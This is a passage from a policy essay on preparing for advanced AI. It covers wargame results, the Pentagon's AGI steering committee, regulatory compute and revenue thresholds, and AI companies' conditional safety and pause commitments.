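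No team in the 43 games delayed its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator nearly always offered that option. In 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The two decisions are not quite comparable, because OpenAI has customers to lose and later models to sell, while a team on the last turn has neither. A company that expected its next model to give it permanent dominance might behave more like the players.

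How often something happens in these games is a poor estimate of how likely it is in reality. If 30 of 43 games ended with several powers, that would show only how often these players produced that ending under these rules. The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. A government that wanted to restrict AI to a few companies could learn from one session that it had no way to tell whether a rival had stolen those companies' models.

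In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams that could neither do research nor regulate developers had few useful actions, so the designers kept the game to a few powerful players. This is realistic if advanced AI stays expensive. To test what happens if it becomes cheap, the designers would have to give small teams powerful models and see whether the large teams could still make agreements that held.

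### Who is planning in Washington?

Some planning has moved beyond exercises. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the secretary of defense to create a committee by 1 April 2026 to prepare the department for advanced AI, including AGI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and all the listed members come from the department or the armed forces.

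The committee has to forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing and propose ways to defend against their AI. It must also develop a strategy for using advanced AI while keeping appropriate human judgement in decisions. It has to meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public, and the committee closes at the end of that year.

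*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the department to announce either, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that the department missed the deadline. Depending on when the committee started, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

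The committee also has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work to people with less authority, who will write an adequate report but avoid the hard disagreements. They think pressure from Congress could prevent this, especially in the 11 months after the report, before the committee closes.

The law does not require the committee to compare a future with one leading developer to a future with many. Some members of Congress have asked related questions. In a letter of 3 March 2026, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks suggested that the committee study the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI. He also asked whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one side an enduring lead, and how the United States would detect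 secret development. He requested a briefing within 60 days.

The answers would help with many of the decisions discussed above, but they concern only two countries. The Pentagon could not learn from them what to do if the leading company refused its terms or if open-weight models caught up.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, created after the voluntary Accord with AI companies, first met on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It will also develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other problems. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

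The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, helps lead the Force, and his office also has a seat on the steering committee. The two bodies' reports are due at about the same time. He could help them share evidence, but the law and the White House have given them different tasks. The committee focuses on military use and foreign rivals, while the Force deals mainly with safety at the companies and the federal response.

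In June 2026, a member of Congress proposed an amendment that would make the Pentagon's chief AI office responsible for preparing the department for AGI's effects on national security (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If Congress adopts it, the office would continue AGI planning after the steering committee closes.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with security and industry experts to discuss "no regrets" steps. The participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, and do not depend on a single milestone. If they are right, planning can begin before people agree on what counts as AGI.

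### The structures that laws assume

Lawmakers have already made guesses about who will develop advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Illinois uses a revenue threshold of $500 million. California's 2025 law uses both measures, and its strictest duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

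These thresholds make sense if only a few large companies can build dangerous models. Regulators can find such companies easily, and the companies can afford to comply. The thresholds also spare small developers paperwork that would cost them a much larger share of their income.

If capable AI becomes cheap, the two kinds of threshold would fail in different ways:

| Change | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold |
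|---|---|---|
| Training becomes cheaper | Misses new models that match older ones with less computing | Misses small developers, however capable their models are |
| A large developer publishes its weights | Covers the developer but not most people who run or slightly change copies | Covers the developer but not small users of the copies |
| A network combines many modest models | Misses it if each model is below the line | Misses it if each company is below the line |
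| A well-funded laboratory sells nothing | Covers a large model only if the laboratory makes it available in a way the law covers | Misses it unless affiliated companies' revenue counts |

Like the Centre for Future Generations' threshold for open weights, the EU's threshold would miss increasingly capable models as training became more efficient. The European Commission can update the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. That could work with ten or twenty developers, but with thousands, the Commission would struggle to find the dangerous developers before they published anything.

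A revenue threshold of $500 million could miss a dangerous developer even in a field with few developers. In 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at about $32 billion although it had no product. A company like this could build an advanced model and use it only internally, without reaching the threshold. Ten developers earning $100 million each would also fall below the threshold, although their combined revenue would be double it.

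The US defence act also relies on user numbers. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, which Basumallik and colleagues describe as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. It excludes systems that the department uses only for research and testing. Yet the most powerful system might have only 50 users, all of them researchers or intelligence officers. The department also has until January 2028 to finish the assessments, by which time developers will probably have replaced many of today's models.

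Another provision depends on officials being able to identify who made a model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Pentagon is barred, with some exceptions, from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Compliance is easy to check when a company sells a service under its own name, but harder when an American supplier builds a product on modified Chinese weights without disclosing their origin.

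Lower thresholds would cover more of these cases but impose large costs on harmless projects. Lawmakers could instead require tests when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, whatever it cost to train. Someone would still have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied, and an open-weight model would have to be tested before its release. Capability rules therefore work best alongside defences that do not depend on finding every developer.

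### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety commitments depend on how far ahead of their competitors they are. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Its revised policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, no longer promises a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

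Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may become less safe. The argument is strongest when several companies are at a similar stage of development. If a rival is six weeks behind and equally determined to release a dangerous model, a six-month pause by the leader delays such a model by only six weeks. The leader may also lose the revenue and influence it needs to promote better safety practices.

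An obvious objection is that the promise doesn't apply when people need it most. Companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety when the race is close and none of them has a significant lead. Anthropic had no lead on Epoch's index in June 2026, and it decides for itself whether a lead is significant.

Suppose four companies are within two months of one another, and each promises to pause only if it is six months ahead. None will pause, even if all four would prefer to stop together. They could avoid this problem by each promising to pause if the other three do. They would then have to agree on what to stop and check that everyone had stopped, which is much easier with four developers than with 40.

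OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The rule lets OpenAI avoid losing customers over a safeguard that no longer protects anyone. But if several companies adopted it, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

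In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious rival if that rival came close to AGI before OpenAI did. To act on this promise, OpenAI would have to admit that it was behind and decide that the rival was careful enough. It has strong commercial reasons to avoid doing either.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. His proposal fits the reasoning behind Anthropic's February policy, because a joint slowdown would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that this was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

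If Meta did not take part, the other companies would have to decide how much of their lead to risk. Judging by Epoch's June figures, even a pause that included every American company could use up most of the lead over China within half a year. The companies could slow down for longer if Chinese developers joined, or if those developers' recent progress depended on copying American models.

An agreement between competitors to slow down could also break antitrust law, which generally forbids companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. Such an agreement might raise prices for customers, and the leading companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their positions. Congress could authorise a narrow agreement, or the Justice Department could say in advance that it does not intend to challenge one. Either step would require the government to support a slowdown, but President Trump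 has resisted stronger rules because he thinks they would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators depends less on rivals, because Anthropic promised to accept them without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with access to internal models could tell whether a company was further ahead than its public products suggested. They could also check whether it had slowed down, as long as the company could not dismiss them for reporting bad news.
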